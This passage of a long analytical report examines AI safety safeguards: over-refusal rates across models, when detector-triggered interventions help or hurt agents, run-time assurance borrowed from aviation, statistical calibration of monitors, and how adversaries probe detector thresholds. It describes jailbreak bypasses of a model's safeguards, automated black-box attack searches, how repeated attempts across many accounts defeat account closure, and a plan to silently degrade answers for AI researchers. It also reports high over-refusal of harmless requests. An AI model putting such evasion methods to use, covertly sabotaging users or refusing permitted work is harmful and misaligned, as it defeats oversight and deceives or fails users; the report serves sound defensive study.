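| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Grok 4.20 and Opus 4.7 both refused every plainly harmful prompt, but Opus 4.7 refused 25 times as many harmless ones. Refusals on harmless targets more than doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, with no measurable gain in safety, because Opus 4.6 already refused everything in the other two columns. Fifteen harmful prompts are too few to show whether Opus 4.7 would resist disguised requests better. The regulated-target prompts also describe legitimate research, so some of those refusals may be mistakes.

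Nearly all of the Claude refusals contained the same reason in much the same form. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals came from a policy filter around the models rather than from the models' case-by-case judgement. If so, most of these refusals are false alarms from a triggered layer.

A refusal does more harm in a chain of tasks than in a chat, because one refusal can end the whole project. In a pipeline of four steps, each with an independent chance of refusal, about 89% of harmless projects would finish at Grok's refusal rate of 3.0% per step. Only 20% would finish at Opus 4.6's rate of 33.3%, and about one in 330 at Opus 4.7's 76.6%. Real refusals are not independent, because they depend on the task, so some projects would run smoothly while others would fail every time. Anthropic's four models refused 10% of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure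 and 84% of those to design an enzyme.

### Does more refusal buy more safety?

Models that refuse more harmless prompts often don't give fewer harmful answers. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared 21 open models, most of them older, on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of the harmless prompts, and the correlation between this rate and the rate of harmful answers was practically zero (−0.032). Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones, while Airavata-7B refused 40.7% and gave harmful answers to 11.7%.

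With only 21 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate trade-off may exist. Moving a single detector's threshold always involves a trade-off, and successive versions of a model can show one too. On cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. A better detector or better training can improve both rates at once, and differences in detectors and training probably explain most of the spread between companies.

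Over-refusal also affects some groups of people more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate of 8.6%. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

Safeguards can harm users who never trigger them. Anthropic abandoned a plan to steer Fable 5 without telling the user. The plan would have affected few people directly, but *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* argues that many more would have suspected sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd. In its hypothetical example, worry over 3% of queries does more harm than an openly announced drop in quality on 0.3%. False alarm rates don't measure this harm. Telling users when a safeguard fires limits it, but also gives attackers information.

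### How a good detector can do damage

A detector can predict failures accurately and still make a system worse when it intervenes, as Vasudev, Russak and colleagues found in *The Intervention Paradox* (2026). They trained a critic, a small language model that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the task will fail. On tasks it had not seen, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94.

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases. Here, it is the chance that the critic gives a higher failure score to a randomly chosen example from a failing run than to one from a successful run. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC does not depend on any threshold, so an operator cannot tell from it how often the detector will raise false alarms in use.

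The critic triggered an intervention when it estimated the probability of failure at above 60%, up to three times per task. Vasudev and colleagues tested two interventions. Rollback undoes the agent's latest action and lets it try again. A warning leaves the action in place but tells the agent that it may be heading for failure and should reconsider. They ran each intervention with the critic's raw scores and with scores corrected for overconfidence, which gives four settings.

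They tested three models on three benchmarks. HotPotQA has questions that require combining several facts, GAIA has research tasks that need web searches and other tools, and ALFWorld has household chores in a simulated home. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Benchmark | Model | No intervention | Best of four settings | Worst of four settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
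| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 23.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 13.4 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

Even with the best setting for each row, the changes range from a loss of 30 percentage points to a gain of 2.8. Intervention never helped on HotPotQA or GAIA. It helped slightly on ALFWorld, where the agents usually failed anyway. The 2.8-point gain is weak evidence, since it is the best of four results and is below four points, the smallest change the experiment could reliably detect. The large losses are far greater than chance would explain.

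Intervention did its damage early, and every success it spoiled was a task the agent would otherwise have finished in one or two steps. When asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen had the right answer immediately. The critic raised an alarm, Qwen began a search, the search set off another alarm, and Qwen ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of tasks MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

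The critic also intervened far too often, despite its good AUROC. In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions, it intervened at least three times on 78, although Qwen got only 42 wrong without any intervention. So the critic interrupted Qwen at least three times on at least 36 questions that Qwen would have answered correctly.

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how the agent reacts to correction. Several of their tests support this. Raising the threshold never brought Qwen back to its original score on HotPotQA. Qwen scored 51% with the critic and 49% with random interventions at the same rate. A perfect detector that interrupted only runs that were going to fail would have added 4 to 8 points, whereas running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11.

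But false alarms also matter a lot. In the test of a perfect detector, MiniMax would have gained 4 points on HotPotQA instead of losing about 26. An agent that copes badly with interruption needs a detector with a very low false alarm rate, and AUROC alone can't show whether a detector has one.

### When does interrupting help?

Whether intervention helps depends on three rates:

- *p* is the share of tasks that fail without intervention.
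- *r* is the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes.
- *d* is the share of successes that intervention turns into failures.

Intervention gains p × r and loses (1 − p) × d, so

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive when p × r is greater than d − p × d. Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives p × (r + d) > d, so intervention helps when

p > d ÷ (r + d)

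In the run of 100 questions, Qwen failed 42 and passed 58. Intervention rescued 7 of the failures and spoiled 11 of the successes, a net loss of four questions. That makes *r* about 17% and *d* about 19%, and at those rates intervention helps only when the failure rate exceeds 53%.

For ALFWorld, Vasudev and colleagues first ran a pilot on 50 tasks. Qwen failed about 89% of the time, and intervention recovered about 12% of the failures but disrupted about 56% of the successes. At those rates, intervention helps only if the agent fails more than 0.56 ÷ (0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%, of the time. Qwen's failure rate was above that threshold, so they predicted that intervention would help, and it did on the full set of 202 tasks. If the agent failed only half the time, as it might on easier tasks, the same rates of recovery and disruption would lower its success rate by 22 percentage points.

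The condition follows from arithmetic, so it always holds for the data that supplied the rates. Its practical value depends on whether a small pilot predicts the results of a larger deployment. Here the pilot predicted the right direction, but Qwen succeeded so rarely that the 56% is based on very few cases. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks for each new use and not intervening in the first two steps. Allowing interventions only after the fifth step reduced the damage on HotPotQA but removed Qwen's gain on ALFWorld, so waiting longer is not a general solution.

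All of these figures measure task success, so they count a spoiled quiz answer and a failed task as equally bad. A safety layer needs weights. If one failure does *k* times as much damage as one spoiled success, the condition becomes

p > d ÷ (k × r + d)

With the ALFWorld rates and *k* = 1,000, the threshold falls from 82% to about 0.5%, so even a clumsy intervention is worthwhile if one task in 200 would otherwise cause serious harm. The rates may also be more favourable for safety interventions, because blocking a dangerous action works even if the agent achieves nothing afterwards, while a rollback succeeds only if the agent then finds a better approach.

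### When is a trigger better than an always-on layer?

The same kind of weighing can decide between the two designs. Let *c* be the average cost of applying an intervention to a harmless request, including delay, a worse answer and the chance of a refusal. Let *H* be the average cost of one harmful output that gets through. The expected cost per request is then

always-on: (1 − b) × c + b × (1 − e) × H

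triggered: (1 − b) × f × c + b × (1 − t × e) × H

The trigger saves (1 − b)(1 − f)c on harmless traffic, because it leaves most of that traffic alone. It adds b(1 − t)eH in harm, because it never applies the intervention to the cases it misses. The trigger is therefore preferable when

(1 − b)(1 − f)c > b(1 − t)eH

The earlier detector has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.05%. If one request in 100,000 is harmful and the detector triggers an intervention that is 90% effective, then over ten million requests this design avoids intervening on about 9,995,000 harmless ones but lets through 4.5 more harmful outputs than an always-on layer would. The two designs are equally good if one harmful output is as bad as about 2.2 million interventions on harmless requests.

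If the intervention costs a harmless user the equivalent of one cent, the trigger is better unless the average harmful output does more than about $22,000 of damage. That average includes the many harmful outputs that do none. If one in a million contributed to a $10 billion disaster and the rest did no damage, *H* would be $10,000. An always-on layer would then be better only if it cost each harmless user less than about half a cent.

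The next table shows how the balance point, H ÷ c, changes with the base rate and the hit rate. The trigger is better when H ÷ c is below the figure shown, and the always-on layer is better when it is above.

| Base rate | Hit rate 80% | Hit rate 95% | Hit rate 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,500 | 22,000 | 110,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 56,000 | 220,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 560,000 | 2.2 million | 11 million |
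| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.6 million | 22 million | 110 million |

A tenfold error in the base rate moves the balance point tenfold, and companies rarely know the base rate of serious misuse to within a factor of ten. Improving the hit rate from 95% to 99% moves the balance point fivefold, because the share of harm the detector misses falls from 5% to 1%. The hit rate can also be much lower on disguised attacks. Google DeepMind's probe missed 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, and at that miss rate the 2.2 million figure falls to about 260,000.

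The false alarm rate hardly matters in this comparison. Raising it from 0.05% to 5% lowers the balance point only from 2.2 million to 2.1 million, because the alternative is to intervene on everybody. The rate matters much more when the trigger uses a harsher measure. If a triggered refusal burdens a harmless user 100 times as much as a mild always-on measure, a trigger with a 0.05% false alarm rate still reduces the total burden on harmless users by 95%, but one with a 1% rate doesn't reduce it at all.

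The rule leaves out the resources needed to run the detector, which a good cascade keeps small. It also treats the always-on measure as an equal burden on every harmless request, though the burden may be close to zero for most of them.

Fable 5.1's system prompt, an always-on layer, stopped about 91% of unsafe replies and added only 0.34 refusals per 100 harmless prompts. Adding the safety instructions only when the detector in the example fired would be better only if one harmful answer did less damage than about 7,500 needless refusals. A harmful answer about weapons could easily do more damage than that, but a tasteless joke would not. The true threshold is probably lower than 7,500, because Anthropic measured the 0.34% on sensitive subjects, and the instructions should cause fewer refusals in ordinary conversation.

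## Can a triggered layer come with a guarantee?

A trigger can miss cases that its tests never covered, so its measured hit rate doesn't guarantee how well it will work in use. Engineers of aircraft and other machines have long used monitors that take control from a system they don't fully trust. Under the right conditions, they can prove that the monitor will act in time.

Language models only partly meet those conditions. A program that checks an AI agent's actions can strictly enforce simple rules, such as a daily limit on payments. But if a detector has to judge what a text means, the available guarantees are statistical and hold only while new traffic resembles the examples used to set the threshold.

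### A simple backup for a complex controller

The computer scientist Lui Sha described a design called Simplex in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Simplex combines a simple program with a complex one so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second (Crenshaw 2008). The complex program performs better, but the simple one is more reliable. A safety check switches to the simple program when necessary, according to *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a University of Illinois lecture based on Sha's slides.

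Suppose a fast but unproven program sorts a list. A few lines of code can check that the result is in order and contains the same items as the original. If the result fails the check, a slower program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list again. The final result is always correct, no matter how often the fast program makes mistakes.

A moving machine can't start over after a failure, so the backup has to take over while recovery is still possible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes states that break no rule now from states in which the system can keep obeying the rules from then on. It calls the second group the safe set. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it is outside the safe set because it can't stop in time.

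*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the Simplex rule as a choice between two actions:

- If the controller's action would leave the system in the safe set, carry it out unchanged.
- Otherwise, carry out the backup's action.

Suppose a car is heading towards a wall and can slow down by 8 metres per second every second. At speed *v* it needs v² ÷ 16 metres to stop, which is 25 metres at 20 metres per second. If the driver's next action would leave the car at that speed less than 25 metres from the wall, the monitor brakes instead. Braking still works because the car has not yet left the safe set, which contains the states from which it can stop in time. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the car never hits the wall, whatever the driver does.

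Engineers therefore have to verify only the monitor and the backup. They can replace the complex controller without repeating that work.

### Correcting an action instead of taking over

A Simplex monitor is a triggered layer with a harsh intervention. Other safety filters look for the permitted action closest to what the controller asked for:

action = the safe action with the smallest difference from the controller's choice

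With 16 metres left to the wall, the highest safe speed for the same car is 16 metres per second. If the driver asks for 17, this kind of filter holds the car to 16 and lowers the limit as the car gets closer. A Simplex monitor would brake fully instead. Like AlphaSteer, the filter runs all the time but changes nothing when the input is safe.

If the monitor raises a false alarm, a small correction is less disruptive than a takeover. But to calculate the correction, the filter needs a measure of how close each state is to danger and a prediction of how every possible action would change that measure. A Simplex monitor only needs to predict what would happen under the controller's next action and under the backup.

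Both designs depend on the model used for these predictions. If the road is icy and the car slows by only 4 metres per second every second, it needs 50 metres to stop, and a monitor set for 25 metres will brake too late. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. Engineers can allow for some uncertainty by planning for the worst case, but the monitor then intervenes earlier and more often.

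### The F-16's automatic recovery

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

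Auto GCAS continuously calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain and takes control when the path is about to meet the ground. It is a Simplex design in which the human pilot is the untrusted controller.

Air Force Magazine reported that the F-16 already had six warning systems, but that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot couldn't respond to a warning, and pilots often ignored the systems or switched them off because the warnings came too early. The team building Auto GCAS therefore required it to be "nuisance free". The abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

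That order makes sense if false alarms lead pilots to switch the system off. If a third of pilots switched off a system that could prevent every crash, it would prevent only two thirds of crashes, far fewer than a system that prevented 98% and stayed on.

Pilots flew test dives at many angles to find the right moment for the system to intervene. They didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The engineers set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, which is too little for a human to react but enough for a computer. False alarms are rare because pilots hardly ever choose to enter the range in which the system acts. The pilot can still override it.

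Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, and states that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. The counts cover only successes, so they do not confirm the 98% figure. The US Navy will also install the system on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

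Adding a second automatic system created a new problem, because pulling up to avoid the ground could cause a collision with another aircraft, and dodging an aircraft could send the jet into the ground. Engineers had to give the mid-air collision avoidance system nine possible manoeuvres and work out which system takes priority.

### Do language models meet the same conditions?

The F-16 system needs a model of the aircraft's state, enough warning time and a backup that engineers trust.

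Language models fall furthest short on the first of these. An operator can record a model's activations exactly, but nobody has worked out which activations lead to harm. Harm also depends on facts outside the model, such as who is asking and what they will do with the answer. Language models may have no equivalent of the F-16's useful gap between normal flying and unavoidable disaster, because a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker can ask the same question.

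Agents are somewhat easier to describe, because a monitor can record what they have read and done. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tracks the most sensitive data an agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. These categories give 60 possible states, grouped into five risk levels. The paper uses recorded runs to estimate the chance that an agent at each level will break a safety rule within five steps. A monitor intervenes when that chance crosses a threshold.

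The monitor caught 94.7% of violations in 72 test runs, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, with a false alarm rate of 11.8%. But most of this performance could come from knowing the task type. In the full set of 357 runs, all 100 communication tasks and 80 of the 100 data-handling tasks ended in violations, compared with six of the 157 technical tasks. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task at the start, without watching the agent, would catch 97% of the violations with a false alarm rate of 12%. The tests therefore give little evidence that tracking the agent's state helped.

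Warning time is less of a problem for language models than for aircraft, because an operator can pause a model before it releases a sentence or calls a tool, but can't pause a diving jet. The difficulty is recognising the danger before the harmful step. An agent might read customer records and save them in a working file, which both look reasonable, and then email the team a summary with the raw records attached.

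The simplest backup is to stop the system. This is usually safe when the system is generating text, but an agent stopped halfway through moving a database could leave the database unusable. Steering, an added instruction or a fallback model may keep more of the service running, but nobody has verified these as thoroughly as engineers can verify an aircraft's pull-up manoeuvre.

### Predicting an unsafe reply

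In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) apply the engineers' approach directly to text. Their method, BRT-Align, is named after the "backward reachable tube", the set of states that lead to failure.

First, a classifier trained on tweets estimates how offensive the reply is at each token. BRT-Align subtracts this probability from 0.5, so a negative score means failure. It then defines the value of a token as the lowest score from that point to the end:

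value at token t = lowest score at t or any later token

If the probability of offence rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and then 0.8, the scores are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3. The value is already −0.3 at the first token, before anything offensive has appeared.

The system has no access to future tokens when it runs, so it uses a small neural network trained to predict this value from the model's current activations. While the predicted value stays above a threshold, BRT-Align changes nothing. Otherwise, it tries small random changes to the activations and applies the one with the highest predicted value.

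The version trained to track danger throughout a reply warned 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average, or 0.14 to 0.2 seconds for a model writing 50 tokens a second. The table shows how that version performed. Its last column covers only prompts that led to offensive replies when the model was not steered.

| Model | Average token at first warning | Offensive replies made inoffensive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.8 | 84.8% |
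| Llama2-7b | 10.2 | 73.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 11.8 | 69.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 7.4 | 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.3 | 67.4% |

These are useful reductions, but a backup that fails on 15% to 46% of the cases it was built for can't support a guarantee. On Llama2-7b, the monitor caught 98% of unsafe replies but also wrongly flagged 25% of safe ones. The steered replies were also less coherent than those from two other methods. For example, one Llama reply included a question about how the reader would feel in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm".

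Auto GCAS checks whether a recovery would still succeed. BRT-Align's learned value instead predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, so it gives no assurance that any correction can still work. Karnik and Bansal's theory does cover whether a correction can work, but they use the simpler value in practice. They also assume that the model always chooses its most likely next token, while commercial chatbots often sample from several.

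### Rules that a gate can enforce

Stronger guarantees are possible when a rule concerns actions instead of meaning. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses gates, programs that allow, block or replace an agent's action before it happens.

Suppose an assistant may transfer at most $500 a day to any one person. The gate keeps a running daily total for each recipient. If the assistant tries to send someone $300, then $250, then $200 in one day, the gate allows the first and third transfers and blocks the second. The total never exceeds $500, and the gate never blocks a transfer that would obey the rule. Both guarantees hold however badly the assistant behaves, provided that every transfer passes through the gate and the gate's clock and records are correct.

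Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule this precisely only if every violation happens at an identifiable step and the gate can recognise that step from the agent's past actions and the facts available to it. Blocking is then a trusted backup, because doing nothing can't break a rule that only forbids actions.

A gate can't precisely enforce "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation". If it allows a payment and the confirmation never comes, it can't take the payment back. If it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed.

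A company may want software that checks whether a set of rules would ever block anything, since a typing error could make a safeguard useless. Ray shows that no program can do this for every rule set if the rules can use two counters that go up and down. Such a check is possible for a simpler language that covers spending caps, quotas and bans on sending anything after a user withdraws permission.

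To enforce the similar-looking rule "Never email personal information to an unapproved address", the gate needs a way to identify personal information. If a fallible detector does this, the gate will enforce the detector's mistakes as strictly as its correct results, so the guarantee must account for those mistakes.

### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

The simple monitor that Schirmer and colleagues tested shows how a triggered layer can come with a guarantee. It gives each step of a reply a safety score and raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a threshold, λ, so a higher threshold produces more alarms.

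To limit false alarms, the operator collects *n* safe conversations that the detector has not seen. For each possible threshold, the operator counts the number, *k*, that would set off at least one alarm, then chooses the highest threshold for which

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the false alarm rate the operator will accept. With 999 conversations and a limit of 1%, this allows nine false alarms, since (9 + 1) ÷ 1,000 = 1%. The extra 1 allows for the next conversation being worse than any in the collection.

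This method, called conformal risk control, keeps the false alarm rate at or below ε on average over the possible calibration collections. An unlucky collection can still produce a threshold that is too high, and a stricter version of the method limits that risk. Under the bound that Schirmer and colleagues use, 95% confidence in a rate below 1% would require at most three false alarms among the 999 conversations.

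The proof works for any detector, however poor, because it bounds only one kind of error. A detector can avoid all false alarms by never firing, or all misses by always firing. An operator who wants to limit misses has to calibrate on harmful examples, and can end up with a threshold that blocks nearly everything.

The guarantee also requires calibration cases and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning they come from the same mixture and their order carries no information. Even then, it covers only the mixture as a whole, so specialists such as virologists can face far more false alarms than other users.

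Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on maths solutions written by Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% of the problems right, and Mistral-7B, which got 26% right. A separate model scored each step. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits, and the simple monitor flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. E-valuator, the more complex method described earlier, caught more wrong solutions but flagged them much later.

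Using Mistral's own confidence in its words instead of the separate model saved computation but weakened the detector. With false alarms allowed on about 30% of correct solutions, the switch lowered the hit rate from over 90% to about 50%. The guarantee did not prevent this because it limits false alarms but not misses.

### Why guarantees on misses need many harmful examples

Even if a detector catches every harmful example in the calibration set, the formula still gives 1 ÷ (n + 1). A limit of 5% on misses therefore needs at least 19 harmful examples, and a limit of 0.1% needs at least 999.

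A long agent task needs a stricter limit at each step. Ray divides the acceptable risk by the number of steps, so a 5% limit over 20 steps becomes 0.25% per step. Meeting that per-step limit requires at least 399 harmful examples, all of them caught. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids the division.

Ray tested 23 detectors on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 harmful ones, repeatedly splitting them in half for calibration and testing. With a 5% limit on misses, every detector blocked everything. With n harmful examples for calibration, the lowest limit the formula can guarantee without blocking everything is 1 ÷ (n + 1). Half of 35 is at most 18, which gives 1 ÷ 19, or 5.3%. Even a perfect detector would have had to block everything, so this result doesn't show that the detectors were bad.

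With a 10% limit on the miss rate, a detector based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of harmful instructions but blocked 78% of harmless ones. With a 20% limit, it missed about 14% of harmful instructions, but the uncertainty was too large to confirm that the true miss rate was below 20%.

Intervening can also change which cases reach a detector next. A blocked agent may stop or try something worse. Two systems can look identical in recordings of unguarded runs and still need different safeguards, so Ray reran agents with the gate in place. The table covers 949 runs for each version.

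| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter detector | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter detector | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller detector prevented most attacks largely by blocking most calls. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, it stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was running. The larger detector stopped 29 and let 22 others succeed, a difference that chance could easily explain. Ray takes the newly successful attacks as proof that blocking changes what an agent does later. A guarantee calibrated on unguarded runs may therefore not hold once the safeguard starts to act.

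### When traffic changes

Suppose a detector flags 1% of safe conversations during calibration. A university then adopts the chatbot, and its students account for 20% of safe conversations. If the detector flags 6% of the students' safe conversations and still flags 1% of the rest, the overall false alarm rate becomes 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%, twice the promised limit.

Misses can rise in the same way. If a detector misses 5% of familiar attacks and 40% of a new kind, and half of all attacks become the new kind, it will miss 22.5% overall. Users complain about false alarms, but few people report an attack that worked. The inputs may change by chance, as when a probe built for short prompts receives very long ones, or because an attacker changes them. The protected model can change too. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that detectors that read a model's visible reasoning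 have generally become less dependable.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* tests whether an operator can detect such a change without labelled examples. The monitor compares a detector's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. At each possible score, it compares the share of each group at or below that score, and it records the largest gap. If 90% of the old scores and 60% of the new ones are at or below 0.2, the largest gap is at least 30 percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm when this gap exceeds a limit set on unchanged traffic.

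The experiment used four safety classifiers and five kinds of change, including paraphrased prompts and prompts in Singlish. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs, but only 694, or 86.8%, counted as valid detections. In the others, it fired before the change, on a matching stream that never changed, or both. With the 100-score window, valid detections came about 40 prompts after the change on average.

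The monitor's delay after a switch to paraphrased prompts depended on the classifier. It was about 28 prompts with DeBERTa, a small text classifier, and 86 with ShieldGemma, a larger one. A single setting for all classifiers would therefore be too slow for some or too sensitive for others.

Real changes would probably be harder to detect. Most of the changed prompts were harmful, so the monitor often only had to detect that harmless traffic had suddenly become harmful. One kind of change was meant to hide harmful passages in long texts, but the software cut off the end of each text, and in 200 of the 300 examples the classifiers received only harmless material. The study also measured changes in the detectors' scores, not in their accuracy, and either can change without the other.

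Ordinary variety in harmless traffic also caused problems. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when that traffic included a mixture of chat, code and creative writing. Recalibrating on a similar mixture lowered it to 2.6%.

An alarm also doesn't restore the original guarantee. The same study used unlabelled prompts to adjust the classifiers' decisions automatically after a change, but the standard method recovered little of the lost reliability for three of the four classifiers.

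Changes confined to harmful traffic are the hardest to detect. In a simulation with DeBERTa, the monitor detected a change at least 80% of the time only when about 20% of the traffic had changed. A method that adds up small differences over time could detect a 4% change, but it took about 930 prompts, and its false alarm rate on mixed traffic was 6.6% in one run and 100% in the other. If only 0.2% of traffic is harmful, just 0.2% of the scores could change even if every attacker switched to a new method. An operator can find such a change only by regularly testing the detector on new, labelled examples of misuse.

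## How well does a trigger hold against people searching for its boundary?

Tests of a detector measure how it handles existing requests, but an adversary writes new ones in response to it, trying variations until one gets through. This is easier when the adversary can see the result of each attempt. But each alarm gives the operator evidence about who is searching, which an always-on layer without a detector doesn't provide.

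### What each side learns from an alarm

If a detector blocks one request and allows a slightly different one, an adversary learns that the threshold lies between them, even if the system never shows its score. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute demonstrated an automated search that improves its attacks using only a system's outward responses. Automated searches had previously been harder to run against companies' systems because companies keep their models' internal numbers private.

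A yes-or-no result is most informative when both outcomes are equally likely. If a detector blocks 99% of an adversary's attempts, the average result carries about 0.08 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. Blocking nearly everything close to a dangerous subject therefore slows a search, but it also blocks harmless requests, which CNAS concludes defenders often have to accept to withstand the newer attacks.

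A wide safety margin also makes an attacker's first successes less useful. Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Amazon researchers got past its safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic therefore considers the bypass minor because it reached only into the safety margin, though the US government took it seriously enough to impose export controls.

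The operator also learns from alarms. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an adversary, and the detector flags 99% of adversaries' requests and 0.05% of ordinary ones. If an account's first request raises an alarm, the chance that the account belongs to an adversary rises from 0.01% to about 17%. If the second request also raises one, the chance exceeds 99%, provided that false alarms are independent. They often aren't, because legitimate work such as a virologist's can set off the detector repeatedly, so a second alarm from such a user adds much less evidence.

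### How many attempts does a search need?

Anthropic reports in Fable 5's system card that the model's cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs of ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, and missed about 0.7%. On average, the model had worked for 27 turns before the safeguards flagged a run.

A trigger that misses about 1% of attacks gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

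Closing the account after *k* alarms changes this a great deal. The adversary fails only if the detector catches each of the first *k* attempts, so

chance of a success before the account closes = 1 − tᵏ

| Hit rate | Closed after 1 alarm | After 5 alarms | After 20 alarms | After 100 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 4.9% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

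But the adversary can open 20 accounts and make five attempts on each, 100 in total, which brings the chance of success back to 63%. Closing accounts then only adds the work of opening about 20 of them, unless the operator can tell that the same person is behind them.

Learning between attempts helps the adversary even more. Suppose the miss rate starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt. The chance of a success before the fifth alarm is then 14%, compared with 4.9% if the miss rate stays at 1%, and the chance before the twentieth is 90%, compared with 18%. Government testers showed this kind of learning in earlier work with Anthropic, when they built an automated system that repeatedly improved a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one.

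The operator has the advantage when serious harm requires several separate successes. If the trigger catches 99% of attempts and the operator closes the account after five alarms, an attacker has about a 0.15% chance of succeeding twice, assuming the attempts are independent. A universal jailbreak removes this advantage, because after the first success the same technique works on the remaining steps.

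Closing accounts also affects harmless users. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, somebody who sends 1,000 ordinary requests a month has about a one in 5,800 chance of raising five alarms in that month. A biologist using Fable 5 at launch could have raised five within minutes, because its safeguards redirected most biology and chemistry requests. An operator therefore has to consider how serious each alarm is, or use a milder response than closure, such as the stricter refusals OpenAI applies to flagged accounts.

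### Should users be able to see the trigger?

Anthropic tried a hidden trigger in June 2026. Fable 5 visibly fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and distillation (using a model's output to train a competitor), but not for requests for help with building frontier language models. Fable 5 would still answer those, but less effectively, according to the original system card, as quoted by Interconnects. Anthropic would weaken the answers without telling the user, using methods that included changing the prompt, steering and a small amount of extra training.

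Anthropic hid a safeguard meant to avoid speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It explained why in a statement that appears in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false alarms.

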